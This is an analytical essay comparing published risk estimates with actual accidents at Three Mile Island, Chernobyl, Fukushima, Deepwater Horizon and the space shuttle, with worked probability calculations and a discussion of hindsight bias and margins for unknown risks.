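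A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. When it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. No instrument directly measured the depth of water over the fuel, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's piping. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they sharply cut the flow from emergency pumps that had started automatically and were working. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

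The study's defenders had a good reply to its critics. In his history for the NRC, Wellock points out that the study had already named small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. A relief valve stuck open is in effect a small leak. The study had also predicted that most core melts would kill few people or none. Its prediction that a melted core would eventually breach the containment was too pessimistic for Three Mile Island, where the molten fuel did not even get through the steel reactor vessel.

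The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) had not described the accident at Three Mile Island. Where its main report discusses human error in emergency cooling, the error is an operator's failure to set valves correctly after a leak. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back a working safety system because their instruments had misled them. The plant also differed from Surry, the pressurized-water reactor in the study. A different company had built Surry, and the steam generators at Three Mile Island held less water, so a loss of feedwater affected the reactor sooner. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, argues that the team had not modeled the Three Mile Island type of reactor, which is only partly right because both were pressurized-water reactors.

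The clearest warning came from another plant by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later established that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written in early 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The study had included this general type of accident but left out its most important human step, the operators cutting back the emergency cooling.

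### Chernobyl

Soviet authorities had made no comparable assessment of the RBMK, the graphite-moderated reactor used at Chernobyl. But in the February 1986 issue of *Soviet Life*, a magazine for American readers, Ukraine's power minister, Vitali Sklyarov, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". If he meant per reactor, this was twice the risk in the American estimate, so his claim looked modest. He gave no calculation or list of scenarios for readers to check.

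On the night of April 25 to 26, 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's unit 4 tested whether a turbine spinning down after shutdown could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. A delay pushed the test into the night shift. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero, and the operators raised it to only about 200 megawatts of heat, below the 700 planned. To hold it there, they withdrew most of the control rods, leaving fewer in the core than the rules allowed. They had also blocked some automatic shutdown signals so they could repeat the test if necessary.

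At low power, an RBMK was unstable because steam forming in its cooling channels sped up the nuclear reaction. An emergency shutdown could also briefly speed up the reaction if most control rods were withdrawn, because the rods' graphite sections displaced water as they entered the bottom of the core. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button, power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months.

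This sequence would have been hard to include in an assessment like WASH-1400. Its fault trees covered equipment failures and operators' mistakes in using the equipment. The Chernobyl operators deliberately put the reactor into a forbidden state and disabled protections to finish a job. This was not sabotage, since they meant no harm, but Rasmussen's team had left sabotage out too because it knew no way to estimate the probability. Lewis and colleagues had been unconvinced by the study's conclusion that accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk.

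Soviet officials at first blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, but in 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers shifted much of the responsibility to the reactor's design and to those who had kept its weaknesses from the operators. During tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, engineers had seen that inserting the control rods could speed up the reaction. The designers told other plants about the effect and promised changes, but had not made them at Chernobyl by 1986. Competent risk analysts might still have failed to foresee the improvised test, but they would have had much less excuse for missing a shutdown system that could increase power.

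### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast. The ground around units 1 to 4 was about 10 meters above the site's sea-level reference. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on the wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 meters in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 meters in 2009. The method relied heavily on the historical record of tsunamis, which covered only a few centuries in any detail.

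In 2002, a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off northeastern Japan, including stretches with no record of one. It put the chance for any particular stretch at about 6 percent in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers modeled such an earthquake off Fukushima and found that water could reach 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site. Not every such earthquake would have produced so high a wave, but 1 in 500 is 40 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for a core melt from all causes.

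According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, TEPCO staff presented the 15.7-meter tsunami estimate in June 2008 to managers including Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who would be running the plant when the tsunami came. They discussed a seawall that would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. In July, Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake panel's assumption and would make no changes at the plant in the meantime. He and Yoshida regarded the estimate as the product of a hypothetical earthquake. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on March 7, 2011.

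Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later the tsunami flooded the area around units 1 to 4 to heights of about 11.5 to 15.5 meters. Seawater disabled the generators or the electrical panels that distributed their power, along with most of the batteries at units 1, 2 and 4. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators, at unit 6, kept supplying electricity. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3, which had been running when the earthquake struck, melted.

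The close match between the calculated 15.7 meters and the actual flood was partly luck. The model assumed a much smaller earthquake and predicted the highest water at the southern end of the site, whereas the real tsunami also came in from the east. A wall built to match the calculation might not have kept it out. Japan's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2022 when it held that the state was not liable. TEPCO could also have installed watertight doors or a spare power supply on higher ground, which would have cost far less than a wall and depended less on predicting the wave correctly.

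The inquiry by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. Under official guidance from 1990, designers did not have to consider a prolonged loss of all alternating current, on the assumption that operators would repair power lines or restore backup supplies, although a tsunami can destroy both at once.

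The American study mentioned tidal waves, but Rasmussen's team dismissed the hazard by assuming that designers would allow for the largest expected wave. The same forum post on *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* is therefore too generous in calling the mention a weak prediction of Fukushima. The study did correctly identify a failure to remove heat after shutdown as one of the main dangers at Peach Bottom, which belonged to the same family of General Electric reactors as the units that melted in Japan. That failure destroyed the Japanese cores, and the team had badly underrated tidal waves as a possible cause of it.

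A risk estimate for a single reactor also gives little idea of what one flood can do to a whole site. If three reactors each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a given year, all three would melt in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. Rasmussen's team did not claim this. It allowed for the generator that two reactors shared, but it calculated the public risk by adding up reactors one at a time and included no scenario in which a single event melted several cores. Analysts comparing predicted accident rates with experience can therefore count Fukushima as one accident or three.

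## Deepwater Horizon: the spill forecasts and the well

On the evening of April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged out of BP's Macondo well, under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that leased the seabed and regulated drilling there, had forecast the likelihood and size of spills in the region. It counted past spills and projected them forward, whereas Rasmussen's team had worked out how a reactor might fail.

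### The model's three steps

*Oil-Spill Risk Analysis* (Ji, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) gives the forecast for the lease sales that included Macondo. The analysts first estimated the chance of a spill. For each source, they divided the number of large spills in American waters from 1985 to 1999 by the amount of oil produced or transported.

| Source | Spills of at least 1,000 barrels, per billion barrels | Spills of at least 10,000 barrels, per billion barrels |
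|---|---|---|
| Platforms, including well blowouts | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Pipelines | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| Tankers | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The expected number of spills, *λ*, is a spill rate multiplied by the oil that a lease sale should yield. If spills occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*λ*). A typical sale in the central Gulf would yield 0.776 to 1.292 billion barrels over 40 years, nearly all brought ashore by pipeline. At the combined platform and pipeline rates, that yield gives 1.2 to 2.0 expected spills of at least 1,000 barrels, and a 69 to 86 percent chance of one or more. MMS published the same range in its environmental statement for the sales, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010).

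According to the forecast, a large spill was therefore likely, but mainly because of pipelines. The estimated chance of a platform spill of at least 10,000 barrels was 4 to 6 percent.

The second step was to estimate where the oil would drift. A computer simulated a spill starting every day at each of 4,125 points in the Gulf, moved it with winds and currents from 1986 to 1999, and counted how often the spills reached each stretch of coast within 30 days. The third step combined the two results. If an area is expected to produce 0.5 spills, and a tenth of the simulated spills from there reach a certain beach, the expected number of spills reaching that beach is 0.05.

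According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators haven't kept up with oil drilling expansion*, the model gave a spill near the well a 7 percent chance of reaching St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, within a month. Oil arrived in 16 days. Each simulated spill was a single release, whereas Macondo leaked continuously, so the arrival doesn't show that the 7 percent was wrong. If 16 daily releases each had an independent 7 percent chance of reaching the parish, the chance of at least one doing so would be 69 percent. The true figure would be lower because successive days have similar weather, but a long leak still has many more opportunities to reach a coast than a short one.

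### The most likely large spill

The rates measure how often spills exceed 1,000 or 10,000 barrels, but not by how much. To estimate spill size, MMS relied on the sizes of past spills. The magazine Resources reported a most likely size of 4,600 barrels for a spill above 1,000 barrels, and a maximum of 26,000 barrels over 40 years of activity on six leases, including Macondo's. *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (Houck, 2010) quotes the agency's Gulf director on how it treated catastrophic failure: "we do a mechanical calculation, just a rote calculation."

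The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels left the well and that ships captured about 800,000 of them. In January 2015 Carl Barbier, the federal judge who tried the civil case, found that 4.0 million barrels left the well and 3.19 million entered the Gulf. The amount he found had entered the Gulf is nearly 700 times the 4,600 barrels forecast as the most likely large spill. By his total, the well released an average of 4,600 barrels every two and a half hours.

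The choice of data explains much of the error. Ji and colleagues used records from 1985 onward because they thought these best represented current technology, much as Feynman had discounted the first flights of new rockets. This excluded the 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, which released roughly 80,000 barrels. They also used only spills in American waters, so their spill rates excluded Ixtoc, a Mexican well in the same Gulf that blew out in 1979. Colburn (2012), in *Necessarily Unpredictable*, puts the Ixtoc spill at 140 million gallons or more, or at least 3.3 million barrels. Colburn says that MMS never mentioned Ixtoc, while the Council on Environmental Quality says that MMS did identify it and its effects.

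A typical spill size is also a poor guide to how much oil will be spilled. According to Resources, spills above 1,000 barrels make up 0.05 percent of spills but nearly 80 percent of the oil spilled. In the low-production case, 1.17 expected spills of 4,600 barrels each come to about 5,400 barrels over 40 years. Adding even a 1 in 740 chance of a 4-million-barrel spill over the same period would double that expected total.

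### How the forecast was used

American agencies must consider environmental effects before they approve a project. MMS did this in stages, with two full environmental statements in April 2007 and a shorter assessment that October of the lease sale that included Macondo. It then approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permits under "categorical exclusions", which exempt classes of routine actions from detailed review. The exclusions it used dated from 1981 and 1986. By 1986 companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, compared with 3,754 by 2010. The exemption did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or new technology, but officials evidently thought that Macondo involved neither. The law also gave them only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

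The Council on Environmental Quality found that the staff who reviewed BP's plan did not analyze blowouts because earlier documents had already covered them. Those documents had concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching shore and do minimal harm. The agency had not considered a catastrophic spill "reasonably foreseeable", given the American record. Houck points out that each review was supposed to be more specific than the last, but in practice each was more general.

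BP's exploration plan, as Houck quotes it, described a platform spill of at most 1,500 barrels a day, too far offshore to cause "measurable coastal impacts". The same plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day and referred to a response plan that supposedly equipped BP for 300,000. The actual flow was 35,000 to 60,000 barrels a day, according to the government estimate quoted in Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010). BP's worst case was therefore about three times too high, but its claim that it could cope with a spill of that size proved false.

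MMS staff compared the worst case with BP's stated capacity, but the environmental documents did not include the figures. The Los Angeles Times found no sign that anyone had prepared for a spill on that scale. MMS's surprise drills often simulated a spill of 50 to 100 gallons of fuel. After the accident, BP officials said that nobody could expect them to have tools ready for an event that had never happened.

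MMS had much better information in its own files. Its deepwater assessment of 2000 warned of spills "greatly larger than those previously analyzed" and raised particular concern about the difficulty of stopping a blowout. Few rigs could drill a relief well at such depths, and the whole effort could take 60 to 120 days. At BP's worst-case rate, a blowout lasting that long would release 10 to 19 million barrels. The assessment recommended further research, but the officials who approved it concluded that no drilling decision needed to wait for the results. By 2007, according to Houck, an MMS environmental statement put the duration of a total loss of well control at half a day.

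An assessment for a Shell rig, also from 2000, contained a similar warning. Houck, citing a news report, says it described deepwater blowouts as harder to control and track, with minimal chance of successful intervention from the surface. In 2003, the pipe connecting BP's Thunder Horse rig to its well broke. The blowout preventer sealed the well, but government scientists concluded that if the preventer had failed, more oil would have spilled in a week than the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989.

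### How the barriers failed

Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished drilling the Macondo well and was sealing it so that another rig could produce the oil later. During drilling, the weight of the mud in the well had held back the oil and gas. The crew was replacing much of this mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom had to hold back more of the pressure. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) reconstructs what followed. BP had an interest in the findings, but its investigators criticized BP's staff as well as its contractors.

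The cement failed first. The day before the blowout, the crew had pumped in cement foamed with nitrogen, and the nitrogen probably separated out, leaving a path for oil and gas outside the steel casing. The cement inside the bottom of the casing also failed, as did a valve above it.

A negative-pressure test should have revealed the problem. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in. The pressure readings and the volume of fluid that came back indicated a connection to the reservoir, but BP's supervisors and the rig crew from Transocean, the rig's owner, decided that the well had passed.

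The crew then went back to replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas began to enter the well. The data showed signs of this for about 40 minutes before the crew acted. By then, gas was already above the blowout preventer and rising toward the rig. The crew sent the flow through a separator that was too small to handle it, instead of straight overboard, and gas spread across the rig and ignited.

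The blowout preventer was a stack of valves on the seabed, with a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The explosions probably disabled the crew's emergency controls. An automatic system could have closed the blades through either of two control units, but one had a faulty valve and the other had weak batteries. BP's investigators thought an underwater robot closed the blades 33 hours later, without sealing the well. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the blades had probably closed on the first night, but that they could not cut the pipe cleanly because it had buckled and lay off center.

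The well had several barriers, but they were not fully independent. The crew's trust in the pressure test probably made them slower to recognize later signs that the well was flowing. In a common-cause failure, the explosions also damaged the controls of the blowout preventer, which should have stopped the flow.

The industry already had evidence that blowout preventers were unreliable. Houck cites an MMS study that found 117 failures in two years in American waters between 1,300 and 6,560 feet deep. A failed part does not always disable a preventer, so this count is a poor measure of how well preventers work in an emergency. A confidential 2009 study for Transocean by the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas found 11 cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and used the preventer. The preventer worked in only six of them. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly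 be anywhere from about 17 to 77 percent, but even 17 percent is alarming for a last line of defense.

### Injury records and BP's risk process

On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. That record showed the crew was good at preventing falls and crushed fingers. Blowouts have other causes, such as bad cement and misread pressures, and these problems can get worse even as injuries become rarer.

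Even seven years without a blowout would have been weak evidence that the risk was low, as the shuttle's first 24 safe flights were. A rig that drilled 35 wells in that time would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophic blowout if the risk were 1 in 4,000 per well, and a 92 percent chance if it were 1 in 400.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by a group of academics and engineers, concludes that BP still had a "trip-and-fall compliance mentality" in 2010.

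BP's risk process covered deepwater blowouts, at least in general terms. Lamar McKay, who had headed BP America, testified at the 2013 trial that the company had identified a blowout as a big risk and that it shared responsibility for managing that risk with its contractors. Robert Bea, an engineer who testified against BP, said the company had not applied its newer safety-management program to Deepwater Horizon, which Transocean owned.

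The risk process was weakest in decisions about the well itself. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton that revealed "systematic failures in risk management". It also found that BP had no adequate way to assess the risks of late changes to the well's design and procedures. BP's own investigators found weaknesses in how the cement team had assessed risk. In 2014 Judge Barbier found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group said there might be no clear evidence that anyone consciously put cost before safety, but thought BP's culture had led people to do so without noticing.

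### Where the defense holds

The industry's main defense was that American companies had drilled in the deep Gulf for 37 years without a major blowout. The record partly supports this. Midé Technology Corporation's list of blowouts in the Gulf, Norway, Britain and eastern Canada from 1980 through 2003 includes only six in more than 1,000 feet of water, and none as deep as Macondo. One catastrophe in 3,754 deepwater wells is a rate of about 1 in 3,750, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 150,000. It was reasonable to call such a blowout very unlikely at any one well.

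But MMS was responsible for thousands of wells, and at that rate another catastrophe was more likely than not within the next 3,750 wells. According to Colburn, an appendix to one of the 2007 statements projected 232 to 272 blowouts over 40 years, but MMS assumed that each would release little oil. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that no major offshore blowout had happened anywhere for 30 years, but the Montara well off Australia had blown out in almost the same way eight months before Macondo.

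The model's defenders can also point out that it served its intended purpose, which was to let officials compare lease areas and see which coasts ordinary spills might reach, and that it forecast a high chance of a spill above 1,000 barrels. But it measured exposure by the amount of oil produced, so an exploration well like Macondo, which produced none, added nothing to the forecast. Its spill rates also did not account for water depth. MMS was therefore wrong to rely on the model for conclusions about the worst spill that one deepwater well might cause.

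The agency's successor has since made this limit explicit. *Oil-Spill Risk Analysis* (Ji, Johnson and DuFore, 2017) uses a record through 2010, which raises the rate of platform spills of at least 10,000 barrels from 0.05 to 0.13 per billion barrels. It leaves spills above 1 million barrels to a separate study that uses statistical methods designed for extreme events. The main model counts Macondo as one spill, the same as a spill of 10,000 barrels.

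## The shuttle's risk recalculated, from the first flight to Columbia and after

One blowout in 3,754 deepwater wells left the true rate uncertain by a factor of about 200. The space shuttle's loss rate is somewhat less uncertain. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. With only two losses, the risk of an average flight could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. Analysts also assessed the shuttle's risk repeatedly over more than 20 years, and near the end of that period they used their latest model to estimate how dangerous the first flights had been.

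### Six assessments of one vehicle

After Challenger, NASA paid for trial risk assessments of two shuttle systems, and broader assessments followed. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the trial assessments showed that a few parts accounted for most of the risk and revealed important failure scenarios that NASA's qualitative reviews had missed.

| Year | What the analysts covered | Calculated risk per flight |
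|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ascent only, for the launch of the plutonium-powered Galileo probe | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | Propulsion and three orbiter systems, during ascent, entry and landing | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Much the same, without links between the shuttle's major elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | Full model | 1 in 67 |
| 2009 | Full model, with inspection and repair in orbit | 1 in 85 |
| Early 2011 | Full model | 1 in 90 |

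Sources report different figures for the 1995 study. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, gives a median of 1 in 145, while Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. 1 in 131 is probably the mean of the same distribution. The 2015 version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues gives results between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90 for the full assessments made after Columbia. The 2014 version gives 1 in 161 and dates the 1995 study to 1985, but both look like misprints, since the other documents agree with the later version.

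GAO described the 1995 study as the first to cover a complete mission, but the study's analysts left out parts that they assumed added little risk. They also left out some outside hazards, such as micrometeoroids hitting anything other than the heat-shield tiles. By 2009, Hamlin and colleagues ranked strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single risk, at 1 in 277. Adding that risk to the 1995 total raises it from 1 in 131 to about 1 in 89. This calculation slightly overstates the omission, because the 1995 study did count strikes on the tiles.

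The unpublished 1998 analysis is the most optimistic of the six, putting the risk at 1 in 234 per flight. It did not connect the shuttle's elements, so it was poorly suited to failures that begin in one element and destroy another, as Columbia's did. Its omissions are a better reason to doubt the figure than Columbia's loss, which does not prove the estimate wrong. Even at that risk, the chance of at least one loss over the program's last 41 flights, from mid-1999 on, would have been 16 percent.

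NASA made little use of the 1995 model. GAO found that it had no instruction manual and needed software owned by the contractor, and that only one NASA employee had managed to run it on a NASA computer. A senior official told managers to feel free to use it as a "limited tool in the risk management tool box". NASA's explanation was that nuclear analysts could draw on failure rates from hundreds of plants, whereas the shuttle had far less data. The lack of data is a fair reason to doubt the model's precision, but a weaker reason to rely on engineers' judgment instead, since the engineers had the same data.

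### Foam

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external tank to keep its fuel cold. The design requirements called for the foam to stay on, but pieces had come off since the first flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, described how managers came to accept foam loss as a maintenance or "turnaround" problem, something to repair between flights.

The most dangerous pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six losses of foam from the ramp before Columbia's last flight, in 1983, 1990, 1992 (twice), 1994 and October 2002. NASA dismissed one of them as an "accepted risk" and did not notice two others. In October 2002 the foam hit a booster. The program manager, Ron Dittemore, later said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*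 that this had been "a turnaround processing issue", not a safety alarm.

Six events in 112 flights is a rate of about 1 in 19. All six crews came home, but this was much less reassuring than it seemed, because even if each event had carried a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, all six would still have returned safely 53 percent of the time. The risk from this source alone would then have been about 1 in 190 per flight, and the flight record did not rule that out.

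On January 16, 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of ramp foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide broke away, according to NASA (2011). It struck the underside of the left wing near the reinforced carbon panels that protected its leading edge. The foam's speed was about 775 feet per second (530 miles per hour), according to the inquiry's findings as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Engineers reviewing launch film noticed the strike the next day.

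Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. Its developers had calibrated it on projectiles of about 3 cubic inches, and the piece of foam that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this alarming result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, but they had no tests near the foam's size to show whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage. With the O-rings, by contrast, NASA had believed a reassuring model that fitted its data badly. For Columbia's carbon panels, the engineers extrapolated from tests with ice, allowing for the lower density of foam.

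Managers concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight and did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, killing its crew of seven. That summer, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel at about the speed of the original strike, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

Risk analysts had come close to identifying this scenario a decade earlier. A study of the tiles in the early 1990s attributed about a tenth of the shuttle's total risk to them. By then only two tiles had come off in flight, one of them because debris, probably tank insulation, had hit it. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that nobody connected the insulation to the tile damage until someone chemically analyzed the cavity left by a missing tile. In their paper,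 published two years before the Columbia accident, they gave foam strikes on the heat shield as a reason to model the shuttle as a whole. The earlier study was about the tiles on the orbiter's belly, however, and the hole that destroyed Columbia was in a carbon panel.

NASA still predicted foam loss poorly just after the accident. On the next flight, in July 2005, Discovery's tank shed a half-kilogram piece from a different ramp, which missed the orbiter. SpaceNews (2005) reported that this was not among the top risks expected for the mission. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," said the program's new manager, Wayne Hale. Managers decided to launch the following flight despite a formal rating of "probable/catastrophic", which technically meant that the shuttle should not fly, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006). Discovery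 flew that mission and returned safely.

In the 2006 assessment, debris during ascent was the largest risk to the shuttle, at 1 in 250 per flight. By 2009, Hamlin and colleagues estimated it at 1 in 840. They attributed the fall equally to reduced foam loss and to the new ability to inspect and repair the heat shield or rescue the crew. They also reported that their total risk of 1 in 85 agreed well with the flight record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. This agreement is only a modest test of the model, because the analysts already knew about both accidents when they built it. The record also includes early flights that were probably much riskier than those of 2009.

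### The first flights in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated how much riskier the shuttle's earlier flights had been by applying NASA's full risk assessment to a series of milestone flights, beginning with the first in 1981. For each flight, the model represented the shuttle's design and operation at the time, but the analysts kept everything that 30 years of flying had taught them about how the shuttle could fail. The results estimate what the risk had been, whether or not anyone could have known it then.

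Benjamin and colleagues give the risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relayed different figures from a Florida Today story published that February: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The most likely explanation is that NASA revised the model before Hamlin presented her paper that September. Rounding does not explain the difference, because the risk falls slightly over those flights in the press version and rises slightly, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10, in the technical one. The newspaper's statement that the shuttle had become ten times safer fits a fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 90, while the phrase "almost an order of magnitude" in Hamlin's abstract fits a fall from 1 in 12. Either figure for the first flight is roughly 10,000 times the managers' 1 in 100,000, so the choice between them hardly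 matters for judging the original estimates.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, although engineers often expect risk to decline smoothly as they find and fix faults. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent.

The calculated risk could also go up. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the calculated risk rose by about 80 percent, beginning with flight STS-88. (This change did not cause the Columbia accident, since the ramp that shed the foam that hit Columbia was made with the older foam.) An assessment from before the change would have been out of date as soon as the new foam flew, even if it had been sound when it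 was finished.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the early risk an analyst could have calculated without knowing about the two accidents. In the recalculated model, they replaced the chances of fatal debris damage and catastrophic booster failure with the much lower values from the end of the program. The full risk was about five times the reduced figure before Challenger's last flight and about three times the reduced figure before STS-86, the 87th flight.

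Dividing the recalculated risk of 1 in 10 by the factor of five implies that a detailed assessment in 1985 would have put the risk at about 1 in 50. Of the managers' 10,000-fold error, a factor of about five therefore came from dangers that a competent analyst might have underrated, and the remaining factor of about 2,000 came from not doing the analysis or not heeding it. Weatherwax's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 suggests that analysts could have produced a figure of about this size at the time.

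The substitution only roughly reflects what was known in 1985. The late values for boosters and debris describe hardware that NASA had since improved, and an analyst who took the O-ring erosion seriously would have entered a higher number. The rest of the model still contained decades of flight data that no one had in 1985, and it is hard to say whether that raised or lowered the result. Benjamin and colleagues call the two fatal scenarios "underappreciated" rather than unknown, because engineers knew before each accident that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. John Shannon, who managed the program in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That may be true of the exact figure, but it was possible at the time to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 50.

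### Whether hindsight made the early flights look too dangerous

If the recalculated figures are right, the shuttle was lucky to reach its 25th flight. On the press version, the chance of 24 safe flights was

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ = 0.07,

or 7 percent. If the technical version means 1 in 12 for the first four flights and 1 in 10 after that, the chance was about 9 percent. Luck of that kind is not rare enough to refute the model. In fact, 24 safe flights followed by a loss are almost exactly as probable at a constant risk of 1 in 10 as at the 1 in 100 that Feynman attributed to working engineers. A risk of 1 in 25 fits better than either, but only by about two to one.

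The later flights make a tougher test. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the recalculated risks, in which the chance of losing the shuttle on flight number *x* is

0.13 × e^(−0.018*x*).

The risks on this curve add up to between five and six expected losses over the first 87 flights, but only one shuttle was lost. If the curve is right, the chance of one or no losses was about 2 percent. Even if the expected number was five, the chance was under 5 percent. This check is rough, because the curve smooths over Hamlin's steps and starts higher than her figure for the first flight, but it suggests that the recalculated risks are too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

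Hindsight could easily produce such an error. After an accident, analysts know which scenario killed the crew, and they have good reason to give it a high probability on every earlier flight with the same design. Equally serious dangers that happened not to cause a loss get no similar increase. If the true early risk was nearer 1 in 25, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of 4,000 instead of 10,000, which is still a huge error. But the hypothetical analyst of 1985 would look much better, because an estimate of 1 in 50 would have been too low by a factor of only two.

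This also affects how harshly to judge the assessments of the 1990s. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding plot them against the recalculated risk, which they treat as the actual risk, and conclude that the assessments were many times too favorable. They attribute much of the gap to the omission of human causes, such as a mistyped constant that nobody caught before a Titan rocket failed in 1999. Some of the gap may come from the recalculation instead, but NASA's models did omit human causes. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that the models of around 2000 did not analyze errors in manufacturing or maintenance, and apparently assumed that astronauts made no mistakes except perhaps at landing. The models also left out the crew's ability to rescue a failing mission and treated some failures as always fatal,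 so Paté-Cornell and Dillon could not tell whether the totals were too low or too high.

### Adding a margin for what the model leaves out

Early failures are common among rockets in general. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures for 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among systems with at least five launches, 21 of 75 early launches failed, or 28 percent. The rate over all launches was about 7 percent.

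The analysts also tried to separate the risks that engineers had understood at the start from those that surprised them. For Soyuz and its sister rocket Molniya, which the Soviet Union developed in great haste, the initial failure rate was about ten times the rate due to known risks. For the American Atlas, the ratio was about three. For Delta, the two rates were about equal, because Delta grew out of an earlier rocket, Thor, whose five failures in its first ten launches had exposed many of the faults. Nobody had made risk assessments for most of these rockets, so the analysts reconstructed the split between known and unknown risks from the failure record. Other methods have given significantly different initial failure rates.

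From this they proposed that anyone assessing a new system should add a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, as engineers already do for weight and cost. The shuttle program ended up costing 4.6 times its original estimate, adjusted for inflation. They suggested a margin equal to the known risk for a cautious design under little time pressure, about four times the known risk for new technology built in a hurry by a hierarchical organization, and up to nine times in the most extreme conditions. If NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a first flight, and the margin is four times the known risk, then the total risk is five times the known risk, so the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500.

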